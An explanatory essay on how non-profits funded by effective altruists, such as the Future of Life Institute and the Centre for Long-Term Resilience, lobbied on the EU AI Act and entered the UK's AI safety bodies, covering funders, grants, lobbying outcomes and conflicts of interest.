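# Should AI risk groups funded by effective altruists lobby in Brussels and Westminster?

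## The groups, their funders and the decisions they try to influence

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to the most effective charities. Part of the movement later turned to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On the longtermist view, they matter more than almost anything else because they threaten every future generation as well as the present one. Many longtermists count advanced AI that escapes human control among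 the worst of these risks.

Fear of an AI catastrophe is older than EA, and plenty of people who hold it have no tie to the movement. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to a few researchers and private donors around 2000 and date the rise of EA people and money within it to about 2015. (Campos founded SaferAI, a French non-profit in the same field, so this is partly an insider's history.)

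The dispute is about how these ideas, and the money behind them, have affected European policy. Since 2021, non-profits whose AI policy work centres on catastrophic or existential risk ("risk groups") have tried to shape the EU's AI Act and the British bodies that test advanced models. Critics say the groups distract from present harms such as discrimination and surveillance, help large AI companies, or give a few rich donors too much say. The groups reply that they argue for binding rules that those companies oppose.

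The critics belong to different camps. AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights group in Berlin, takes long-term risks seriously but complains in a position paper that longtermism and EA "receive outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and the politics of the current US administration. The claim about the administration is hard to reconcile with events in September 2026, when its officials, as Nolan and Forlini reported, attacked EA as a threat to American dominance in AI. The officials were trying to keep regulation from being considered.

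### How Brussels and Westminster decide

An EU law starts with a proposal from the European Commission. Ministers of the member states, sitting as the Council, and the elected European Parliament then each settle a position on the draft. Negotiators from the three institutions meet in closed talks, known as trilogues, to agree on one text, and the Council and Parliament vote on the result. The AI Act went from proposal to political deal between April 2021 and December 2023. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, then had to turn broad duties into detail. A group that wants to influence such a law needs people in Brussels for years who can read each draft and get meetings with all three institutions. That costs money, and groups that already have contacts inside the institutions have an advantage in the closed talks.

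British ministers can move faster because they can set up a body, fund it and choose its head without passing a statute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026); it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce of the same year. In February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute and, as Fortune (2025) reported, ended its work on societal risks such as bias and misinformation. Neither step needed a new law. Influence in London therefore depends more on a small number of ministers, advisers and appointments, and a new government can easily reverse what the previous one granted.

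Policy advice can come with the prospect of private money and staff. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, Ord, a founder of effective altruism, asked Parliament to back a new Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks and an independent National Extreme Risk Institute, at a cost of £8.26 million. He added that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million more, and that senior risk experts were interested in working there.

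### Who pays for which group

The largest EA-linked funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. It grew out of a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2014, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Open Philanthropy Project*. It has since granted more than $4 billion across all causes, according to its home page, as cited in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*. Campos and Schiff put its grants for reducing extreme AI risk at $330 million by 2023 and call it the field's main grantmaker.

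Open Philanthropy's clearest stake in Westminster is in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that advises the government on AI and biosecurity. It recommended a grant of £4 million over three years for general support, and offered to match donations from others pound for pound, up to another £3 million. CLTR announced both on 10 October 2024, in a notice preserved in Longterm Wiki's *New grant announcement and match fund now live*. If other donors gave the full £3 million, CLTR would receive £10 million in total, £7 million of it from Open Philanthropy, which matters for the argument about independence.

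It is fair to call CLTR EA-funded. By June 2022 it had already received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose principal backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. CLTR also appears in Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, a list of organisations that entrepreneurs have supported through that charity.

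The same holds for the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), though it is a different sort of organisation, a charity and research centre that gives AI safety researchers and training programmes a place to work. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a general grant of £1,268,000 in March 2025. It followed grants of £563,600 for general support and £640,000 for a coworking space, and the three total about £2.47 million. Open Philanthropy files the 2025 grant under capacity building, and the money would most likely affect policy slowly, by adding to the supply of people whom a government or think tank might later hire.

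The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that lobbies in Brussels, now relies on a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, though critics often place it under the same donor as the other groups. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*, an entry in the conservative Capital Research Center's database, values the gift at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. Open Philanthropy has given $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, or about 0.3% of that amount. Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015, according to Campos and Schiff.

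The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls Buterin its "largest donor by far" on its *Finances* page and rules out money from governments, Big Tech and any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. It spent $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. In 2024 it spent about $17 million but raised just $85,000 from individual and new donors, and its endowment covered the rest, according to an earlier version of the page.

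Whether this makes FLI EA-funded depends on how one classifies Buterin, and the label explains little. In March 2026 Buterin set out how his views on AI risk differ from FLI's, according to MEXC's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin clarified his position on his donation* (2026). He also denied that the gift involved him in FLI's policy decisions, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*, and FLI likewise gives him no role in them. Tallinn, by contrast, has donated to FLI and sits on its five-member board, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. Buterin's gift was unconditional and has already been paid, so it gives him little leverage over FLI. It also lets FLI spend tens of millions of dollars a year without persuading anyone else that its work deserves support, which is a worry about accountability more than about control.

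The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, started with European money. CFG's *Funding principles* page says its seed funding came from the Tanka Foundation and from the Dreamery Foundation of its co-founder Steven Schuurman, and that the two cover its baseline costs for five years. The Dreamery Foundation has also backed pro-climate and pro-European parties. Other donors, including the American arm of Giving What We Can, an EA organisation, and ARIA, a British government research agency, fund particular programmes. CFG therefore has some EA-linked money, but its base funding came from elsewhere, and the page does not give the proportions.

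The Future Society and Pour Demain are two smaller groups that work on the governance of advanced AI. The Future Society began in 2014 as an incubator at the Harvard Kennedy School and later became an independent think tank, according to InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*. Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank with an office in Brussels. Several EA-funded groups work on the same subject, but that is not evidence that these two share their donors, and calling either one EA-funded would require identifying a specific grant.

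### The objection to donor influence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches tech culture, has mapped hundreds of organisations that warn of AI catastrophe and traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Weiss-Blatt put the total at more than $1 billion and concluded that the movement is top-down, with no grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that the field is more fragmented than that, and that rich people agreeing about a risk is no argument against it.

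Adelstein is right about the risk, but the objection is about access. A funder that can decide which think tanks are able to hire doesn't need to dictate their conclusions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) calls itself independent and non-partisan, and on its *About* page it promises government "genuinely impartial thinking". It is also open about drawing inspiration from some of the ideas of effective altruism, as well as from private-sector risk management and social justice. Even if all of this is true, the critics' point stands, because a funder that picks people who already share its priorities can leave them entirely free. CLTR also offers officials "extra hands", which a department short of expertise will find useful and will get from the organisations that donors chose to support.

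The sharper charge concerns the main funder's ties to AI companies, which Politico set out in October 2023 in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment round in Anthropic in 2021. At the time of the article, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they govern. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that the kind of licensing regime some grantees favoured would entrench the leading companies.

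Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no equity, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that many grantees do not share the funder's worries about catastrophe. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. That would prevent him from profiting personally, but he would still have an interest in the company's success, because a more valuable Anthropic would mean a larger budget for the causes he supports.

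People in the field also disagree about the OpenAI grant because some think it sped up a dangerous technology. According to Campos and Schiff, its defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy more say over the company's approach to safety. Anyone who accepts that defence will find it harder to believe that the same funder gets no say at a think tank it supports.

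Groups across this field normally depend on foundations, however. Many European digital-rights groups, whose AI work centres on discrimination, surveillance, privacy and other fundamental rights, also rely on their grants. The largest dedicated source for work on technology governance, the European AI & Society Fund, paid out around €4 million in 2025 and €13.6 million since 2020, according to *Strength in small numbers*, an essay by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). The essay also cites an estimate that the digital industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU. CFG was arguing for more funding, but the gap is too wide for any resulting bias to matter much.

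The risk groups are small next to the companies but can look rich next to the digital-rights groups. FLI alone spent more than ten times as much in 2025 as that fund gave out, although FLI works worldwide and passed on over half of the money. If foundation funding disqualified a group from lobbying, both the risk groups and the digital-rights groups would have to stop lobbying, while the companies could continue. The fairer complaint is that funding is concentrated, which applies most to CLTR and LISA, where one funder's grants are large.

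### What disclosure covers

Open Philanthropy publishes a database with the size and purpose of its grants, which is how outsiders know about the £4 million. FLI publishes audited spending and its American tax return, and has an entry in the EU's Transparency Register. CFG names its donors on its website without saying how much each gave, and refers readers to an annual financial overview for more.

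British rules require little of this disclosure. The statutory lobbying register covers consultants who lobby for paying clients, so it excludes a think tank that briefs ministers on its own behalf. Centre Think Tank's *Following the money* (2025) describes a sector in which too many organisations, including registered charities, reveal little about their funders. CLTR's main grant is unusually visible by comparison.

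Naming a donor doesn't always reveal who chose to give the money. CFG lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, but many different donors give through funds held there. Open Philanthropy makes some of its grants through one of those funds, as Inside Philanthropy notes, but nothing links that fund to CFG. Regranting causes a similar problem, since a charity that FLI supports may be funded indirectly by Buterin's gift.

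A grant record also doesn't show what the funder hoped to achieve. Open Philanthropy paid for a fellowship that placed technology staff in the US Congress, and told Politico that nobody screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Its own document of August 2022 had said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity". The published sum, nearly $3 million, doesn't show whether applicants' beliefs affected their selection.

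## How risk groups lobbied on the EU AI Act and what came of it

The risk groups' longest campaign in Brussels was over who should be responsible for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The company that trains such a model is usually not the one that uses it to screen job applicants or advise patients. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the law to place duties on both. It won that principle but not the mandatory outside checks it also wanted, and other risk groups were still asking for stronger checks in November 2026.

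### The gap in the 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A tool for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, so its seller would have had to test it, document it and allow for human oversight. A language model with no particular purpose didn't fit any category. If a small firm had built a recruitment tool on OpenAI's GPT-3, all of these duties would have fallen on the firm rather than on OpenAI. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, described the later effort to fit such systems into the Act as forcing "a square peg into a round hole".

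FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 and published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* on 4 August 2021. The paper asked for a risk assessment covering all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses (quoted in a reader's note, *Brakel2021FLIPosition*). It also proposed that a new European AI Board have the power to change the Act on its own (according to a second note, *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*). Its example of harm was GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence, an ordinary case of bias.

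Six days later a group of academics, most of them from two Cambridge research centres, pointed to the same gap. In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) wrote that it was unclear whether the maker of a general system or the firm adapting it had to meet the requirements. They urged the Commission to settle this before these systems dominated the market. One of the six signatories, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the Scientific Panel that advises on enforcing the rules.

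### FLI drafts the missing articles

Slovenia, which held the Council presidency in late 2021, added an article on general-purpose systems, but its draft still placed few duties on their makers. In March 2022 FLI proposed its own legal text in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). Under this text, makers would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible". They would also have to assess foreseeable misuse and keep looking for new risks after release. An accredited outside body would check each system before it went on sale. A firm that adapted a system for a high-risk use would also take on a provider's duties.

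FLI argued for this mainly on grounds of discrimination and fairness to European business. It said that hundreds of firms would build on a few mostly American systems, so one flaw could spread to all of them, and that small companies could not inspect the systems they had bought. FLI acknowledged in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) that it took much of the point about small companies from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI.

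FLI's staff described the work differently when speaking to effective altruists. In a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum in January 2022, Brakel and Uuk, who were then FLI's whole EU team, named the "(existential) risk" of increasingly powerful AI as a priority in Europe. On the *About us* page of its website about the Act, FLI instead writes of promoting "beneficial development". The two accounts are compatible, because the same duties would apply to a biased model and a dangerous one. But an official who read only the 2022 proposals could easily have missed why FLI cared so much.

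Max Tegmark, FLI's president, put the case to a parliamentary hearing on 21 March 2022. Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, reports that Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell supported it. Muller compared general-purpose AI to chemicals, whose makers have responsibilities even when they don't know how buyers will use them. Jones also counted Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, among those who agreed, but in her quoted remarks she made a different demand, that organisations deploying high-risk AI should have to publish a fundamental rights impact assessment before each use.

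In May France, which by then held the presidency, proposed requiring makers of general-purpose systems to show adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to run a risk management system. FLI's newsletter reported this under the heading "France backs major FLI position". FLI had held a workshop for parliamentary assistants shortly before (Jones, 2022, *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*), and France was among the governments it had approached.

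The timing is consistent with successful lobbying by FLI, but others supported the same idea. ALLAI had published the same argument, and Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP, had already put a version of FLI's definition into a draft opinion. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and FLI's Risto Uuk complained in a joint article, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022), that the Slovenian text failed to address the harms. FLI most likely sped up the progress of an idea that several others shared and gave officials wording they could use.

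### Politico's profile of November 2022

Politico profiled FLI in November 2022. According to a summary by NEWS.am, the group had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act over the previous year, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Some people worried that FLI represented a technologists' fear of unlikely threats and might divert attention from more pressing problems, but most agreed that its three-person team had been effective.

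Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and credited them with legal and technical expertise, though he found them sometimes "a bit too worried about technology". Zenner was well placed to judge, but he wasn't a neutral observer, because Voss had taken FLI's side on the definition. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of European policy, answered the worry about distraction by citing harms that had already happened, namely plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on algorithms built to maximise engagement.

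FLI's other main demand at the time supports his reply. The Commission had proposed to ban manipulative AI only where it used "subliminal" techniques, which FLI thought too narrow. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the Act, supported a broader ban, and the final Act also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm.

### From ChatGPT to the November deadlock

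The Council settled its position in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out how. It also exempted makers whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. Large technology companies had pushed hard to shift compliance onto the firms using their models, according to *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying.

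Parliament began from a tougher position. In March 2023 Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, Brando Benifei, proposed to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities. The next month the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of effective altruism, joined the AI Now Institute and others in a brief opposing any exemption for general-purpose AI. More than 50 institutions and individuals signed the brief, whose release Hendrix (2023) covered in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*. On this demand, at least, FLI agreed with some of the movement's sharpest critics.

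The text Parliament adopted in June was narrower than the March proposal. Makers of "foundation models", a term that overlaps heavily with general-purpose models, would have to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that AI had produced their models' output and summarise the copyrighted material in their training data. Chander thought the text covered too little.

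In July 2023, FLI also asked for the same duties on every general-purpose system, an outside assessment before release and an independent EU agency (Brakel and Uuk 2023, *FLI Position Paper*). It wanted makers to check who their customers were and what those customers used the model for, as banks do. It wanted the Council's exemption deleted because a large company could escape the law by adding a line to its instructions. It opposed separate classes of model because a maker might withhold a system from European firms to stay in the class with lighter duties.

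Some of these demands had support from AI companies. Brakel and Uuk noted that Microsoft and OpenAI favoured forms of customer checks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a need for independent audits. FLI says it works closely with leading AI developers on its policy positions. In the closed talks, however, the largest companies asked for much less regulation than FLI did:

- Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when a customer deployed them for a high-risk use. In October it asked negotiators to reject a special tier for advanced models.
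- Microsoft wanted references to independent experts removed. Its paper of 13 October argued for covering only the most capable models, days before the public learned that negotiators were considering tiers.
- Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording beside each institution's.

The talks broke down on 10 November. Parliament and Spain, which then held the presidency, backed stricter rules for "high-impact" models, including adversarial testing before release and audits afterwards. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) describes how France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions. The three countries have close to half the EU's population, so with one more government they could have blocked the Act in the Council.

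FLI responded with a public campaign. Its page *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that companies could ignore a voluntary code, citing X, which had left the EU's code on disinformation. It also argued that downstream firms could not fix a model's training data or test its design, so exempting the maker would leave the risk with those least able to reduce it. The newsletter *Save the EU AI Act* blamed the proposed exemption on two years of lobbying by American technology companies, along with French and German AI firms. It named the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which speaks for 45,000 businesses, as an ally, and cited a poll in which over 80 per cent of respondents opposed the exemption. Control AI, which also campaigns on catastrophic risk, had commissioned the poll with YouGov, so the poll is weaker evidence than the alliance's support.

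### What the final Act adopted

The deal of December 2023 created two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every maker of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The second tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their makers must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A maker can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below that threshold.

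| What FLI asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Duties on makers of all general-purpose models | Yes, mostly on documentation and copyright, with lighter terms for open-source models |
| One set of duties, without separate classes | No, two tiers |
| Outside assessment before release | No, makers evaluate their own models |
| Checks on customers | No general duty |
| No exemption for ruling out high-risk uses | Yes, the duties apply whatever the instructions say |
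| An independent EU agency | Partly, an AI Office inside the Commission |

In a statement of March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and two allied watchdogs judged that the Act had "largely exempted" general-purpose AI apart from a few transparency duties. That is fair for the many models below the threshold but understates the duties above it. The result was mixed for FLI, because a maker can no longer shift all responsibility to its customers but still mostly assesses itself. In June 2025 FLI was asking for the Code of Practice, the voluntary document on how to comply, to require qualified independent checks, according to its entry in Germany's lobbying register, *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (Bundestag Lobbyregister, 2025). Corporate lobbying also weakened the Code, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's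 *Coded for Privileged Access*.

### Money, meetings and influence

The companies had far more resources. Corporate Europe Observatory put the technology sector's EU lobbying budgets at €113 million a year, up from €97 million in 2021. FLI had a Brussels team of three in late 2022, according to NEWS.am. Its spending is harder to compare because non-commercial groups have not had to declare a lobbying budget since September 2021, according to LobbyFacts's card for The Future Society (2024). The sector's total also covers all its EU lobbying, not only on the AI Act.

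Meetings were just as lopsided. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI in 2023, counting up to 12 October, and 185 of them were with companies or trade associations. About one in ten was with civil society. Senior Commission officials held 97, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. (That makes 87 per cent for industry, although Corporate Europe Observatory later gave 78 per cent without explaining the difference.)

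These numbers measure access, which can be a poor guide to who wins. MEPs' meetings peaked at 67 in March 2023, when Parliament's negotiators proposed tougher rules, so some of the meetings were companies reacting to a setback. The Commission publishes only the meetings of commissioners, their close advisers and directors-general, not those of the staff who do much of the drafting. Counting meetings also gives a courtesy call the same weight as a decisive conversation. The Future Society, which received €365,000 from FLI in 2023, had the equivalent of only two full-time lobbyists, yet it met commissioners' advisers about the Act three times between 6 October and 30 November, as the talks neared their end.

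FLI has influence that a count of its meetings would not capture. It runs a widely used website on the Act and publishes a newsletter every two weeks. On the page carrying Uuk's *The AI Act* (2021), FLI says the newsletter has over 40,000 subscribers and calls it the "go-to resource" for EU policymakers. Officials who rely on a lobbying group to follow a law may come to share its view of which questions matter, though subscriber numbers can't prove that this happens.

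The meetings that probably mattered most took place in national capitals, so neither count of Brussels meetings includes them. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI in the EU*, used process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step and tests rival explanations against the record. Wang found that EU lawmakers resisted the American companies until June 2023. They retreated after two European start-ups, France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, won over their own governments. The start-ups had private channels to ministers, and their technical claims seemed more credible because European technological independence was at stake.

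Wang's study is an undergraduate thesis from Peking University, but other evidence points the same way. The watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory counted twelve high-level meetings between Aleph Alpha and the German government from June to November 2023. Mistral's co-founder and lobbyist, Cédric O, was a former French digital minister. Unlike Wang, the watchdog thinks large American companies had already softened Parliament's text in the spring of 2023. Both could be partly right, since the June text was narrower than the March proposal but still stricter than the companies wanted.

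None of this shows how much of the outcome was due to FLI. Parliament's negotiators, small-business lobbies, academics and digital-rights groups all wanted to keep rules for model makers, and ChatGPT had made the subject hard to ignore. FLI has its strongest claim to influence in 2021 and 2022, when few others were drafting text on the subject. By late 2023 it was one member of a coalition that stopped a full exemption but couldn't prevent a weaker deal.

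### Enforcement and the advisory bodies in 2026

The makers' duties took effect in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. It can demand information, evaluate models and order changes, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fundamental rights impact assessment that Chander had called for covers only certain deployers, who must carry it out from 2 December 2027.

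In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, published by the news service MLex in March as enforcement approached, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. Bertuzzi added that the unit's catastrophe-focused agenda "holds increasing sway" and could influence how the EU regulates AI companies. "Links" is vague, and a shared background doesn't show that an official favours a donor or a former colleague. The Act also directs part of the Office's work towards systemic risk, so its officials would focus partly on large-scale harm whoever they were. The concern is stronger where officials have discretion, such as in deciding which risks to investigate first.

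People from this field also lead one of the two expert bodies that advise the AI Office, the Scientific Panel, which can alert the Office to systemic risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has served as executive director of The Future Society. The other body, the Advisory Forum, represents outside interests. On 16 November 2026, its members elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Neither body can fine a company or clear a model for sale.

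The same month, The Future Society, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two MEPs, Stuart Russell and others. The Commission had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents they had had, whether these affected the EU and what they had changed since. In the letter, the groups and those who joined them asked the EU to follow such requests, where necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also backed a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board and argued that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

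Their remaining demand concerns an issue on which FLI lost in 2023. The strictest duties still depend largely on what companies declare about themselves, and the groups want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a model used and how it performed in tests.

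## How people linked to effective altruism entered the UK's AI safety bodies

Britain had no AI bill for lobbyists to amend, so people who feared an AI catastrophe gained influence in Westminster mainly by advising ministers and taking government jobs. They already had some contacts there. Tiratelli (2023), in *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, reported that Moskovitz, Tallinn and other EA donors had given £242,000 to the all-party parliamentary group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers. A Cabinet Office source told Tiratelli of a "revolving door" between EA-affiliated research centres and the civil service. Tiratelli's examples were a mentoring service funded by the Centre for Effective Altruism and run by a civil servant on a career break, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), set up by two former civil servants. The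 word of one anonymous official is weak evidence of how much these contacts mattered.

CLTR's private advice to officials is harder to assess than its income. The closest published proposal from the same circle is Ord's plan for a National Extreme Risk Institute. The government created an institute in 2023, but only for AI, and the resemblance doesn't show that anyone acted on Ord's evidence. CLTR was not among the first partners the government's AI taskforce named that year, though such a list wouldn't show informal advice.

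### The government's turn to safety in 2023

The UK government's starting point was *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper of 29 March 2023 that covered how people use AI but not how models are developed. That spring ministers promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to accelerate Britain's capability in large models, according to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. By 18 June, when the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair, ministers were giving safety research much more prominence, as the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* shows. They modelled the taskforce on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, which could make decisions quickly.

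AI companies played a large part in this change. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes how Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser, learned that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had told the White House they did not fully understand their own models. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. Early in 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, a convincing fake of his own voice. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened human existence. But a former official recalled Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that the focus on safety was "putting people off AI".

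On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) and announced a seven-member advisory board. Three members were national security officials, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and a fourth was a senior family doctor. The others were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend; and Matt Clifford, an investor who was also helping to organise Sunak's summit. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped to plan the research programme. The first partners included ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, which work on risks from advanced AI, as well as a cybersecurity firm and a group that studies public participation in technology.

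Ministers took the same concern to the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. A draft declaration from mid-October warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" and of systems that might reduce human control, according to Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*. The draft also covered AI's benefits for health, education and clean energy. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, told a Lords committee that Sunak had announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). He launched it on the summit's second day, making the taskforce permanent.

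### What The Citizens found

The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, investigated four of these people before the summit. Byline Times published the findings in October 2023 as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which also refers readers to a Politico story on "Silicon Valley doomers" and Sunak's AI agenda. The ties listed in the article fall into two groups.

| Person | Ties to EA | Ties to companies |
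|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Advised Open Philanthropy, and lived with its then executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI; Karnofsky later advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center; on the board of Ought, which received $5 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX fund | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 |
| David Krueger | $2.34 million in grants from EA funders; careers mentor for the EA group 80,000 Hours; helped to obtain a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, Bengio's research institute | None listed |
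| Yoshua Bengio | The same grant to Mila | $10 million from Google to Mila since 2016; adviser to ServiceNow, a software company with British government customers, which bought his start-up |
| Matt Clifford | None listed | Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of DeepMind, invested in Clifford's firm, Entrepreneur First |

These facts are specific, and some came from the organisations themselves. For example, The Citizens cited Open Philanthropy's own disclosures for Christiano's relationship with Karnofsky. It inferred that the "combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" explained the summit's agenda. It did not identify a decision in which any of the four had favoured a funder or former employer, and it ended each profile by asking why the government had chosen that person.

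The case against Christiano is the most serious. The taskforce chose ARC Evals, the testing team of the Alignment Research Center, as a partner while Christiano, the centre's co-founder, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and may well have been the best choice. But this was a potential conflict of interest even if Christiano had no part in the decision, and the public needed to know whether he did. Byline Times asked the technology department whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and got no answer.

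Byline Times was less careful with Krueger, writing that the researcher had "personally received" about $2.3 million. The Citizens' own report lists five grants and does not say that Krueger kept the money. Grants of this size to an academic usually pay for students, staff and computing. They could still make a researcher reluctant to offend a funder, but that is a weaker charge than personal enrichment.

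The investigation closely connected only one of the seven board members, Christiano, to EA. Bengio's and Clifford's main ties were to companies. Clifford's profile contains no EA connection, and it pads out the link to DeepMind with a lawsuit over patients' data that a court had struck out. The movement's influence was probably greater among the technical staff and partners, some of whom came from AI safety organisations.

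### Expertise, conflicts and formal powers

The government's best defence was that it had few people to choose from. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the technology department employed about 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. Companies also paid far more. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", the taskforce wrote in a report quoted by Computer Weekly.

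That answer partly supports the critics' case, because an employer that offers a mission instead of a high salary will attract people who already believe in the mission. Effective altruist donors had also spent years funding AI safety research and training, so any shortlist of qualified people would probably have included some of their grantees, even if the minister drawing it up had never heard of effective altruism.

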